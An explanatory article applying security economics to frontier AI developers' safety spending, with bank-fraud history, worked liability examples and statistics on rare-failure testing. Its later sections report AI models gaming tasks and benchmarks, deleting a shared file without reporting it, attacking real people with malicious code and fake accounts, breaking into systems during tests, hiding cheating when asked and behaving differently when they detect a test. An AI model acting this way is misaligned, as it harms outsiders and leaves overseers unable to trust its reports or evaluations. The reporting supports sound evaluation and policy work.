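# The security-economics analysis of underinvestment in frontier AI safety

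## What is security economics, and why apply it to AI developers?

Security economics is the study of how incentives affect the protection of computer systems. Its starting point is that the organisation best able to prevent a failure often does not suffer the harm it causes, which helps explain why systems stay insecure even when better protection exists. The field took shape around 2001, out of research on bank fraud. Economists and lawyers have since applied its reasoning to the companies that build the most capable AI models, asking whether they too leave others to bear the harm from failures they could have prevented.

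### The bank card comparison

The founding case concerns cash machines. Customers sometimes found withdrawals on their bank statements that they had not made. In the United States, the bank bore the loss. When Dorothy Judd sued Citibank over several such withdrawals, the bank argued that its systems could not be wrong. The judge ruled that this argument put "an unmeetable burden of proof" on the customer. Federal rules then required American banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks had no such obligation. According to *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, a 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, they told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives must have robbed them. Anderson did the research while advising customers who were suing the banks.

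Moore (2024) recounts in *Security Economics*, an introductory guide to the field, that Britain suffered more fraud per head, even though one might expect the British rule to suit the banks better.

More surprisingly, the American banks spent less on security. Anderson reported in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) that British banks managed PINs in hardware security modules, which are in effect small computers locked in a safe, while most American banks just encrypted PINs in software. British bankers wanted the modules so they could cite them when fighting a customer's claim. An American bank gained from a module only if it cut fraud, and most saw no point in buying one. The refund rule also didn't bring the flood of false claims that British bankers had predicted. Customers' lies cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year.

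Anderson (2012) recalls that the spending gap puzzled him until May 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested that British banks had grown careless because the law shielded them from the cost of fraud. The 1993 survey suggests how that worked. Most frauds exploited blunders in the way banks had built and managed their systems, and few involved codebreaking, so cryptographic hardware did little to stop them. Branch staff sent complainants away, so the banks had no central record in which to spot a pattern, and dishonest employees knew that nobody was likely to catch them.

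In December 2001, Anderson concluded in *Why Information Security is Hard* that insecurity results at least as much from perverse incentives as from weak technology. About 17 people heard him present the paper. The first workshop on the subject followed in June 2002, and a discipline developed from there.

The bank comparison is suggestive but thin evidence. It rests on a few countries that differed in more than their refund rules, and on interviews, court papers and published reports, since the British banks had no proper count of their own complaints. The ranking also changed later. Hayashi (2019), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, compared the United States with Australia, France and the United Kingdom and found that the United States now had the highest rate of card fraud. According to the Atlanta Fed's (2020) summary of that work, the American rate for in-person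 payments was more than three times that of each of the others in 2012, 2015 and 2016. American customers still had strong protection against fraud losses, so the refund rule cannot explain the change. Hayashi pointed to the late arrival of chip cards, the rarity of PINs and Americans' heavier use of credit cards.

Part of that delay does fit the theory. A chip protects a payment only if the bank issues a chip card and the shop buys a terminal that reads it. Until October 2015, American banks bore the loss from fraud even when the shop lacked the equipment. The card networks then moved the loss to shops that had not upgraded, and the share of in-person debit and credit card payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5 percent in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022, according to a 2025 briefing that Hayashi wrote for the Kansas City Fed. In-person fraud still rose on debit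 networks that traditionally relied on signatures, from about 10 cents per $100 spent in 2017 to about 15 cents in 2021, while it fell from 6.5 cents to under 4 on networks that traditionally ask for a PIN. The French figure was about 1 cent. Hayashi leaves the causes open, though missing PINs and criminals' copying of card data may both have contributed.

Incentives can matter more than technical measures, as seems to have happened in the 1990s, when the banks with better equipment had worse fraud. But making one party pay for losses does not guarantee good protection, especially when several parties have to act together.

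### The economic terms

The bank story is an example of *moral hazard*, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. Economists usually illustrate the term with insurance, where a driver with full cover may drive less carefully. Moore thinks moral hazard has been a minor problem in cyber insurance so far, because policies leave much of the harm from an attack uncovered.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that produced it. Varian's example was a home computer that criminals take over and use, along with thousands of others, to flood a website with traffic. Anderson wrote in the 2001 paper that the owner might happily spend $100 on software to protect the computer but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon or Microsoft.

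Some benefits of security spread so widely that they amount to a *public good*, something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Knowledge of how to defend against an attack is close to a public good. Firms undersupply such goods because each would rather wait for another to pay. Moore adds that excluding people is sometimes a choice. Microsoft once withheld security updates from people running unlicensed copies of its software, but later gave them to everyone because patching one user's machine makes other users safer.

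*Information asymmetry* exists when one side of a transaction knows more than the other about what is being sold or insured. A software company knows how much testing it did, but the customer sees only the price and features. This asymmetry can lead to *adverse selection*, in which bad products or bad risks crowd out good ones, as in the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. In cyber insurance, for example, an insurer that cannot tell careful firms from careless ones has to charge them similar premiums. These premiums are a bargain for the careless firms but too high for the careful ones, which drop out and cause premiums to rise further.

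The *least-cost avoider* is the party that could prevent a given harm most cheaply. For the hijacked home computers, Varian proposed that the network operators carrying the hostile traffic should pay for the damage, since they could press their subscribers to install protection or supply it themselves. Anderson and Moore note in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that legal theorists have long known the underlying principle that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk. The American refund rule was sensible by that test, because a bank, unlike a cardholder, can inspect the bank's software.

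*Underinvestment* means spending less on safety than would minimise the total cost to society, which is the expected harm plus the cost of prevention. Past a certain point, further precautions cost more than the harm they avert. The American banks reasonably accepted $15,000 a year in false claims because a serious programme to stop them would have cost more. An accident at an AI company, or a year without one, is therefore not enough to show whether the company is underinvesting.

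### Frontier developers and what they spend on safety

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading examples, and Meta, xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them or follow close behind. Like the banks, frontier developers build and run systems whose inner workings outsiders can hardly inspect.

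An AI developer's safety investment is the money, staff and computing power it uses, and the delay it accepts, to lower the chance or size of harm from a model. It includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, research on making models do what their developers intend, monitoring how customers use them, and guarding the model files against theft. Delay is easy to overlook because it appears in no budget, but a company that holds back a finished model for two months of tests gives up two months of sales. Nobody yet knows with much confidence which of these measures improves safety the most. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) finds little consensus beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and testing.

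Some safety spending pays for research. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) treats safety research as a public good because once one company has worked out a better method, rivals can use it without paying for the work. A developer that counts only its own gain will therefore do less of this research than everyone together would want.

### Who gets hurt

How strongly the market pushes a developer towards safety depends on who is harmed when something goes wrong. A *product accident* harms the developer's customers, while a *third-party accident* harms outsiders who bought nothing and had no say. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives small and large AI examples of both. In a small product accident, a customer follows a model's bad advice and comes to minor harm. In a large one, a company might install another firm's AI coding agent, which then introduces a bug that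 shuts down a major technology platform. A small third-party accident might involve a model reproducing somebody's copyrighted text. In a large one, a model still in testing might copy itself to outside servers and commit serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

If customers know a product is dangerous, they will pay less for it or go elsewhere, so the seller loses money even if no court gets involved. In the simplest economic models, this pressure alone can produce the right amount of care. Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, reviews why real markets fall short of that. The less customers can see of a product's safety, the further care tends to drop below the efficient level. A firm's reputation can make up some of the difference, but less so as competition increases.

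Even this imperfect check is largely missing for accidents that harm third parties. Neither the developer nor the customer has a financial reason to adjust the price for a danger to strangers. The pressure has to come instead from courts, regulators, public anger or the developer's own scruples. Trout concludes that market discipline is weakest for catastrophic accidents of this kind.

The line between the two is not always clear. The coding-agent bug starts as a product accident, but most of the people locked out of the platform would have no dealings with the firm that made the agent. Deliberate misuse is also hard to classify. Trout leaves it out because people cannot buy insurance for harm they intend. But it gives the developer much the same incentive problem as a third-party accident, because if a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victims will mostly be outsiders.

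### Why developers might spend too little

Writers on AI policy suspect four causes of underinvestment in safety. The most direct, which Weil calls the primary market failure in AI risk, is that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of greater capability while third parties bear most of the risk. Another is that safety is hard to observe, so a careful developer may earn no reward. Developers may also be racing, each afraid that a delay would let a rival take the market. Finally, everyone's safety may depend on the least careful developer, which would weaken the case for any single company to do more. All four are plausible in theory, but the evidence on how strong they are in practice is uneven.

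### Where AI differs from computer security

Card fraud causes frequent, small losses. Americans make billions of card payments a year, so Hayashi could calculate fraud in cents per $100, and anyone who changes a rule can see how the figure changes. Much of computer security is less well documented because companies prefer to keep attacks quiet, but breaches are at least frequent. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will ever have a large set of incidents from which to estimate the more speculative risks, such as AI help with a biological attack. Minor AI failures are common, but it is far from clear that counting bad answers would help much in estimating the odds of a disaster.

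Computer security is also mostly a contest with human attackers, and one remedy is to catch them, as Anderson recommends in his 2012 memoir. The Rustock botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010, earned its operators about $3.5 million and cost everyone else roughly a hundred times as much, so arresting a few people would have cost far less than the damage they did. The same remedy applies when criminals misuse AI models. But an AI system may also do harm with no attacker involved, through an error or, as Schwarcz and Wolff allow, by turning against people. The police then have nobody to arrest, and the developer becomes the obvious candidate for least-cost avoider.

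Finally, thousands of companies sell software, while only a handful train frontier models. This is a difference of degree, since a few firms also dominate operating systems and cloud computing. Having so few developers makes it easier for a regulator to know them all, and perhaps for the developers to reach agreements among themselves. It also means that a fault in one model can affect many users at once, and that researchers studying whether a rule has worked have very few companies to compare.

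## How much of a catastrophe would the developer pay for?

A company that cares only about profit will keep spending on safety until another dollar saves it less than a dollar in expected losses. That budget is sensible if the company bears all the harm it causes. But an AI catastrophe could cost far more than its developer owns, and the developer has no financial reason to prevent the losses it could never pay for. A model from computer security gives a sense of how much this might lower its safety spending.

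### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. They assumed that each extra dollar of protection reduces the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm chooses the amount that minimises the sum of its spending and the expected loss from a breach.

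In the simplest version, the chance of a breach is p/(1 + az). Here p is the chance without any extra protection, z is the amount the firm spends, and a measures how well the spending works. If a breach would cost L, the firm chooses z to minimise

z + pL/(1 + az).

At the best level of spending, the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, so apL/(1 + az)² = 1. Solving for z gives

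z = (√(apL) − 1)/a.

If apL is 1 or less, even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

The model's most famous result is that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss the firm would expect without extra protection. This holds for two broad families of curves, one of which includes the simple curve above. For that curve the maximum is 25 percent, which the firm reaches when apL = 4.

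The 37 percent figure assumes that a firm can buy protection in small amounts with no fixed costs, so it doesn't hold in general. An indivisible safeguard that removed the whole risk would be worth buying at almost any price below the full expected loss. Moore adds that Gordon and Loeb picked their curves for mathematical convenience, and that their model has no attacker who adapts to the defence.

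A similar curve may fit everyday AI errors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses the same formula for the cost of mistakes such as toxic output or unqualified advice, because error rates tend to fall in a regular way as training data grows. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, as Gordon and Loeb did. The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model considers only average losses, so it would treat a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people would much rather lose the $1 billion, so society would probably want to spend more on preventing a catastrophe than the model suggests.

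### An example with invented numbers

Gordon and Loeb counted only the firm's own loss, which can be much smaller than the total loss. Moore gives the example of Equifax, an American credit bureau that exposed the records of 143 million people in 2017 but did not bear all of the resulting harm. Other lenders may have faced more fraud, and the US government had to worry about employees with security clearances whose financial information had been exposed.

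To see how such a gap affects spending, suppose that an AI model has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs society $1,000 billion. Let a be 4 per $1 billion, so that the first $250 million of safety spending halves the risk. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.

If the developer had to pay for all the harm, apL would be 80. The developer would spend about $1.99 billion a year on precautions and cut the risk to 0.22 percent, which would also be best for society. If the developer could lose at most $50 billion, apL would be only 4, and it would spend $0.25 billion a year and leave the risk at 1 percent. Compared with full liability, it would save about $1.7 billion a year on precautions, but the expected harm to society would be nearly $7.8 billion a year higher.

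| Most the developer can lose | Its yearly safety spending | Remaining yearly risk | Expected yearly harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.5 billion | nothing | 2% | $20 billion |
| $25 billion | $0.10 billion | 1.4% | $14 billion |
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | 1% | $10 billion |
| $400 billion | $1.16 billion | 0.35% | $3.5 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $1.99 billion | 0.22% | $2.2 billion |

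The developer with $50 billion at stake spends 25 percent of its own expected loss, the largest share that is ever worthwhile on this curve. The best level of spending for society is about 10 percent of the total expected loss. A developer could therefore show that it follows the Gordon-Loeb rule, and even spends an unusually large share of its expected loss, while spending an eighth of what would be best for society.

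The limit on losses also affects the decision whether to run the model at all. Precautions and expected losses together cost the developer only $0.75 billion a year, so a model that earns it $1 billion looks worthwhile. The total cost to society would be about $4.2 billion a year even with the best precautions. If the model's benefits to everyone came to $3 billion, it would be better not to release it. The formula doesn't include that option because it covers only how much to spend on safety.

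### Why the developer's loss has a limit

Company law sets one limit. Shareholders can lose what they invested, but courts normally can't make them pay the company's remaining debts. Once the damages exceed what the company has, it goes bankrupt and its creditors, including the victims, share what is left. Lawyers call a party *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the damages a court could award.

The 2026 essay *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* imagines an AI company worth $800 billion and an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The company could lose at most its full value, or 16 percent of the damage. Because much of that value is goodwill, the essay supposes that losses beyond about $400 billion, or 8 percent of the damage, would no longer matter to the company.

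Once the damages exceed what the developer can pay, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that an accident that killed a million people would already bankrupt the company, so a higher death toll would cost it nothing more. This weakens the developer's incentive to contain a disaster as well as to prevent one.

Trout cites studies of environmental damage in other industries, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling, as strong evidence that firms take less care when they could not pay for the harm, and notes that compulsory insurance can help. In theory, such a firm could instead take more care, because money it spends on safety is money it would otherwise lose to its victims if it went bankrupt, which makes safety slightly cheaper. But if the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the discount is only about a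 cent on the dollar.

The government may lower the limit further by rescuing the developer. Economists call the carelessness that comes from expecting such help *charity hazard*. Trout thinks it could affect AI developers because some of the disasters that experts warn about would force the government to respond, and because politicians in both main American parties increasingly see the industry as vital to the economy and national security. Besides a bailout, the help could include cheap loans, government contracts, or public money for emergency services and victims.

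Suppose shareholders in the invented example expected a rescue to preserve half of their $50 billion. They would then have $25 billion to lose, and the developer would cut its safety spending to about $0.10 billion a year, leaving a risk of 1.4 percent.

A rescue is far from certain, though. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the companies responsible got little charity, although they relied on the government's emergency response. The nuclear industry faced a public and regulatory backlash after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. A developer that expects similar treatment has more reason to be careful than one that expects a bailout.

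The developer may also avoid paying because nobody can prove that it contributed to the harm. After an engineered outbreak or an attack on a power grid, investigators might never learn that an AI model had helped, or which one. Even if they did, the developer could blame the business that deployed the model. In Tsoy's main model, only those businesses pay for accidents, because an AI company doesn't fully control how its customers train and deploy its AI. If a court had only an even chance of tracing the catastrophe to the developer, the developer's expected loss would halve, with the same effect on its spending as the rescue.

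A disaster could be disruptive enough to stop the legal system from working, according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute. If it killed everyone, nobody could sue. The developer's owners and staff would die too, which gives them a powerful reason to prevent it. But self-interest makes them count only their own lives, and the prospect of great wealth might lead them to accept a risk that most other people would refuse.

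### Which developers could pay?

Trout examined whether the main AI companies could pay a $20 billion claim, choosing that figure because it is roughly the most insurance any company can buy. The largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, seem to be worth a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several.

The technology giants could clearly pay. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions.

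Startups were in a weaker position. Their main assets are algorithms, brands and skilled staff, which creditors can't easily sell. California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, so researchers at a failing company there could leave for a rival. Trout thought a sudden $20 billion claim would probably bankrupt companies such as Mistral and Cohere, but that Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might be able to raise the money from investors. OpenAI, worth $300 billion, might too, unless the claim frightened its backers into selling. Trout considered xAI safer because it had a huge computing centre and the support of Elon Musk, the world's richest person.

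Those figures are now well out of date. A fast-growing company can still lack spare cash. Trout noted that OpenAI's revenue had risen from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, yet by one estimate it lost $5 billion in 2024, and its own projections implied a loss of as much as $14 billion in 2026. A company losing that much would probably have to ask investors to cover a $20 billion judgment. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, according to a November report in International Business Times UK. That may give it more money to draw on, but a parent company doesn't automatically owe its subsidiary's debts, so much depends on how the two are legally connected.

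Anthropic has already survived a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which received final court approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That was about three-quarters of the annualised revenue Trout estimated for the company in mid-2025. But a $20 billion claim would be 13 times as large and might well come at a worse time. EconoFact observes that AI companies face lawsuits before the industry is profitable, so they look to venture funding and insurance to cover the cost.

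A company's market value before a disaster can also overstate what victims would get afterwards. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper on the financial risks of the AI boom, points out that companies are investing trillions of dollars based on revenues in the tens of billions. Trout warns that a major accident could help cause a bust. The developer's shares would then collapse just as the claims came in, and investors might be unwilling to invest more.

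Trout nevertheless concludes that inability to pay is not the main reason to expect too little care from AI developers. This was a surprise because earlier work by both Trout and Weil had treated it as the central problem. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident. Trout thinks competition for market share and the optimism of startup founders are at least as important as inability to pay.

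The thought experiment is plausible, but it is only an intuition about two people. The $20 billion figure comes from Trout, who was asking what insurers could do to improve safety, so it reflects how much insurance is available rather than how much damage an AI system could cause.

But no single firm could pay for a large enough catastrophe, as Friedman (2025) argues in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. The paper notes that one estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and every developer is judgment-proof against a loss of that size. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, expresses doubt that any AI firm could fully cover even a catastrophe on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage. That seems too pessimistic about Alphabet or Microsoft, which could probably find $125 billion, though it may be right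 about most of their smaller rivals.

In the invented example, even a very large company could spend far less on safety than society would want. If the catastrophe would cost $16 trillion and the other numbers stayed the same, society would want the developer to spend about $8.7 billion a year, cutting the risk to 0.06 percent. A company that stood to lose $2 trillion would spend $2.9 billion a year and leave the risk at 0.16 percent, nearly three times as high. A company with $50 billion at stake would still spend only $0.25 billion a year and leave the risk at 1 percent.

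Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever a bankrupt one cannot. That would put more money at stake and give rivals a reason to watch one another. But their combined wealth is also limited, and it could shrink quickly if the disaster turned investors against the whole industry.

No AI accident has yet caused losses anywhere near this scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, finds that incidents seem to be getting rarer relative to AI use, while the most a single incident could cost is rising. Its example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that made up a refund policy. By 2026, developers faced a growing number of lawsuits over deaths.

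Developers trying to avoid smaller accidents like these may still take precautions that help against accidents too large for them to pay for. Guarding the model files against theft, for instance, helps whether the thief wants to commit fraud or build a weapon. Trout makes a similar point about human extinction, arguing that reducing the risk of lesser catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two are correlated. The argument is weaker for precautions that would matter only in an extreme case, such as a plan to contain a model that has copied itself across the internet. By the time the company needed such a plan, it might already owe more than it could pay.

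## Can buyers tell a safe model from an unsafe one?

A developer that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe might still spend more on safety if safer models sold better, or if investors and governments favoured the companies that made them. But buyers, investors and governments would first have to know which models are safer.

### The market for lemons

Akerlof's used-car market shows what can go wrong when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Moore gives a version with 20 cars that look alike, ten good ones worth $2,000 each and ten bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer has an even chance of picking a good car, so might offer the average value, $1,500. But nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Buyers realize this, assume that any car on offer is bad, and pay only $1,000. The good cars stay unsold, although buyers would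 have paid $2,000 for a car they knew was good.

Anderson's 2001 paper applied the argument to software. A vendor may believe that its program is secure, but customers can't check, so they won't pay extra for it. They choose by price and by features they can judge, such as the user interface, and vendors focus on the same things. In *Economics* (2020), a textbook chapter, Anderson recalls that antivirus buyers in the 1990s chose the $10 product over the $20 one. A seal or certificate can help only if buyers can trust whoever issues it.

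A used car's quality is mostly settled before it goes on sale, whereas a software company decides how secure to make each new version. The company's customers therefore face both hidden information and hidden action. Anderson illustrates the difference with Volvos, which have a reputation for safety but whose drivers have more accidents. Bad drivers may choose Volvos, which would be hidden information, or people may drive faster because they feel safe in one, which would be hidden action. With an AI model, the hidden information is how dangerous the model is, and the hidden action is how much work the developer did to make it safer.

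Better-informed customers would mainly help prevent product accidents, since customers have little financial reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Preventing third-party accidents depends more on what investors and governments can find out.

### What outsiders can see

Customers can compare models by price and by scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. To judge safety, they can read the system card, in which a developer describes a model's tests and known faults. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that most public data on the safety of AI models comes from developers' own evaluations.

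A developer's own tests can leave out things a buyer would want to know. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported near-perfect results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, without an audit for cheating. Kouremetis tested 22 models from various developers on hacking exercises and found that they cheated in 37.1 percent of their passes, for instance by looking up published solutions. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 percent to 26.1 percent.

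Customers can also judge a model by their own experience and other people's complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users have reported, 3.4 percent of them severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI classifier sorted them. A popular model could also attract more complaints because more people use it. Another catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes no case in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence. That is mildly reassuring, but an agent that succeeded might have escaped detection and so not been listed. Laws requiring developers to report incidents could make these records more complete.

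Investors may be able to question managers and see internal documents before they put money in. They still depend on what the company has measured, and they have reason to care about losses only up to the value of their stake.

Governments can examine the models much more closely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests frontier models before and after release. For one investigation, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) read the models' full written reasoning and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Even with this access, they lacked detailed information about how the developers had trained the models.

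None of these outsiders can tell how likely a rare, severe failure is, which they most need to know to judge the risk of catastrophe.

### Failures common enough to count

Some kinds of unsafe behaviour are easy to measure because they happen often. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

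Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 such scenarios, running each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. InternetUA reports 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7. The developer's name does not always indicate how often a model cheats, since two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent of runs. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data.

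A business choosing an AI agent can now use a tracker to look up how often each one cheats, and pay more for an honest one. This is good evidence that the lemons argument doesn't apply to every kind of safety. It is unclear whether many businesses will pay more, because the tracker is so new.

Cheating rates depend on the situation, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gaps between models. Kouremetis found that a strict warning against cheating cut the average rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent but made four models cheat more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found in experiments with 20,111 agents that those that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A rate measured on single agents could therefore mislead a customer who plans to run them in teams.

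The measured rate of cheating also depends on how it is counted. Kouremetis reports that NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3 percent of its Cybench logs. That figure is much lower than 37.1 percent partly because it covers failed attempts as well as passes. NIST cautions that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

Buyers would learn more if everyday cheating predicted serious harm. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, links the two, and some evidence supports this. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But nobody knows how much a lower cheating rate reduces the chance of a disaster. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences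 of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, which is closer to measuring the risk of a catastrophe. The rate was 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. The danger also depends on how many people try, how good the model's advice is, and whether anyone could carry it out.

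### Why rare failures can't be ranked

Suppose testers run two models 100 times each. If one cheats in 0.8 percent of runs and the other in 62.8 percent, the testers should see about one cheat from the first and 63 from the second. If the models instead fail once in a million runs and once in 100,000, the testers will almost certainly see no failures from either, although the second is ten times as dangerous.

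A clean record does put a limit on the failure rate. If a model fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a model completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, when that bound is small. So 300 runs without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1 percent.

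| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

Järviniemi and colleagues' results show how difficult it is to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. They gave eight models simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to plant malicious code on uninvolved outsiders. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent, a gap too large to be due to chance. Claude Mythos 5.1 did it once in 300 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 never in 300, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never in 500. The upper limits on these three models' true rates are about 1.6, 1 and 0.6 percent, so buyers can't tell from this test which of the three is safest.

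Even these limits may be too low. The 300 runs consisted of three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and a model may tend to behave the same way each time it runs the same scenario. In the worst case, the 300 runs would provide only as much evidence as 100 runs on different scenarios, and the limit would be 3 percent.

A model can also score zero for more than one reason. In Opus 5.5's written reasoning, the usual reason for not attacking was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. In GPT-5.5's, it was usually a practical obstacle, so GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier.

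Buyers could hardly tell a safe developer from an unsafe one by their records, because each year of operation is a single trial and there will never be enough years to compare. The hypothetical developer with $50 billion at stake left a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, while the best level of spending for society would have cut it to 0.22 percent. That developer would have a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 98 percent for one that spent the best amount for society. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show that a developer's risk was below 1 percent a year.

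Companies can run millions of simulated tests much faster than that, but 3/n holds only if the tests resemble real use. Testers may not think of the situation that leads to a disaster, and a criminal will look for the model's weakest point instead of trying requests at random.

### When a model recognises the test

Tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. AISI encountered this problem while investigating an incident in its own laboratory. In July 2026, it gave several models a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to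 a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues published a replay of that run. They stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

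The testers also asked the model about the plan directly. With about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it continued attacking when it resumed the task. Asking a model how it would behave is therefore a poor substitute for watching it work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes another set of AISI tests, in which most of the five models would not admit to cheating when asked.

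Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 in the 100 simulated scenarios, but they also showed much more awareness that they might be in a test of whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at spotting a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

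Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it stated that the responses from its software tools were fabricated. It might be more careful on a network it believed was real. But the July incident began with a model treating real people as simulated, so an attack is still a bad sign even if the model excuses it by calling the target fake.

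Running more tests doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model passes 300 tests but detects that 270 of them are tests. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent.

### Does the developer know?

Unlike the sellers in Akerlof's market, who know which cars are bad, AI developers may not know how dangerous their models are. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, and that the company learned only in August of a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other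 incidents as serious.

If the car sellers knew as little as the buyers, all 20 cars could sell for $1,500. The good cars would stay on the market, but sellers would earn no more for them than for bad ones. Forcing sellers to reveal what they knew wouldn't help, because they would have nothing to reveal. Both sides would need a better way to inspect cars. In AI, that means research into, for example, tests that models can't recognise as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues are already trying to make their simulations more realistic.

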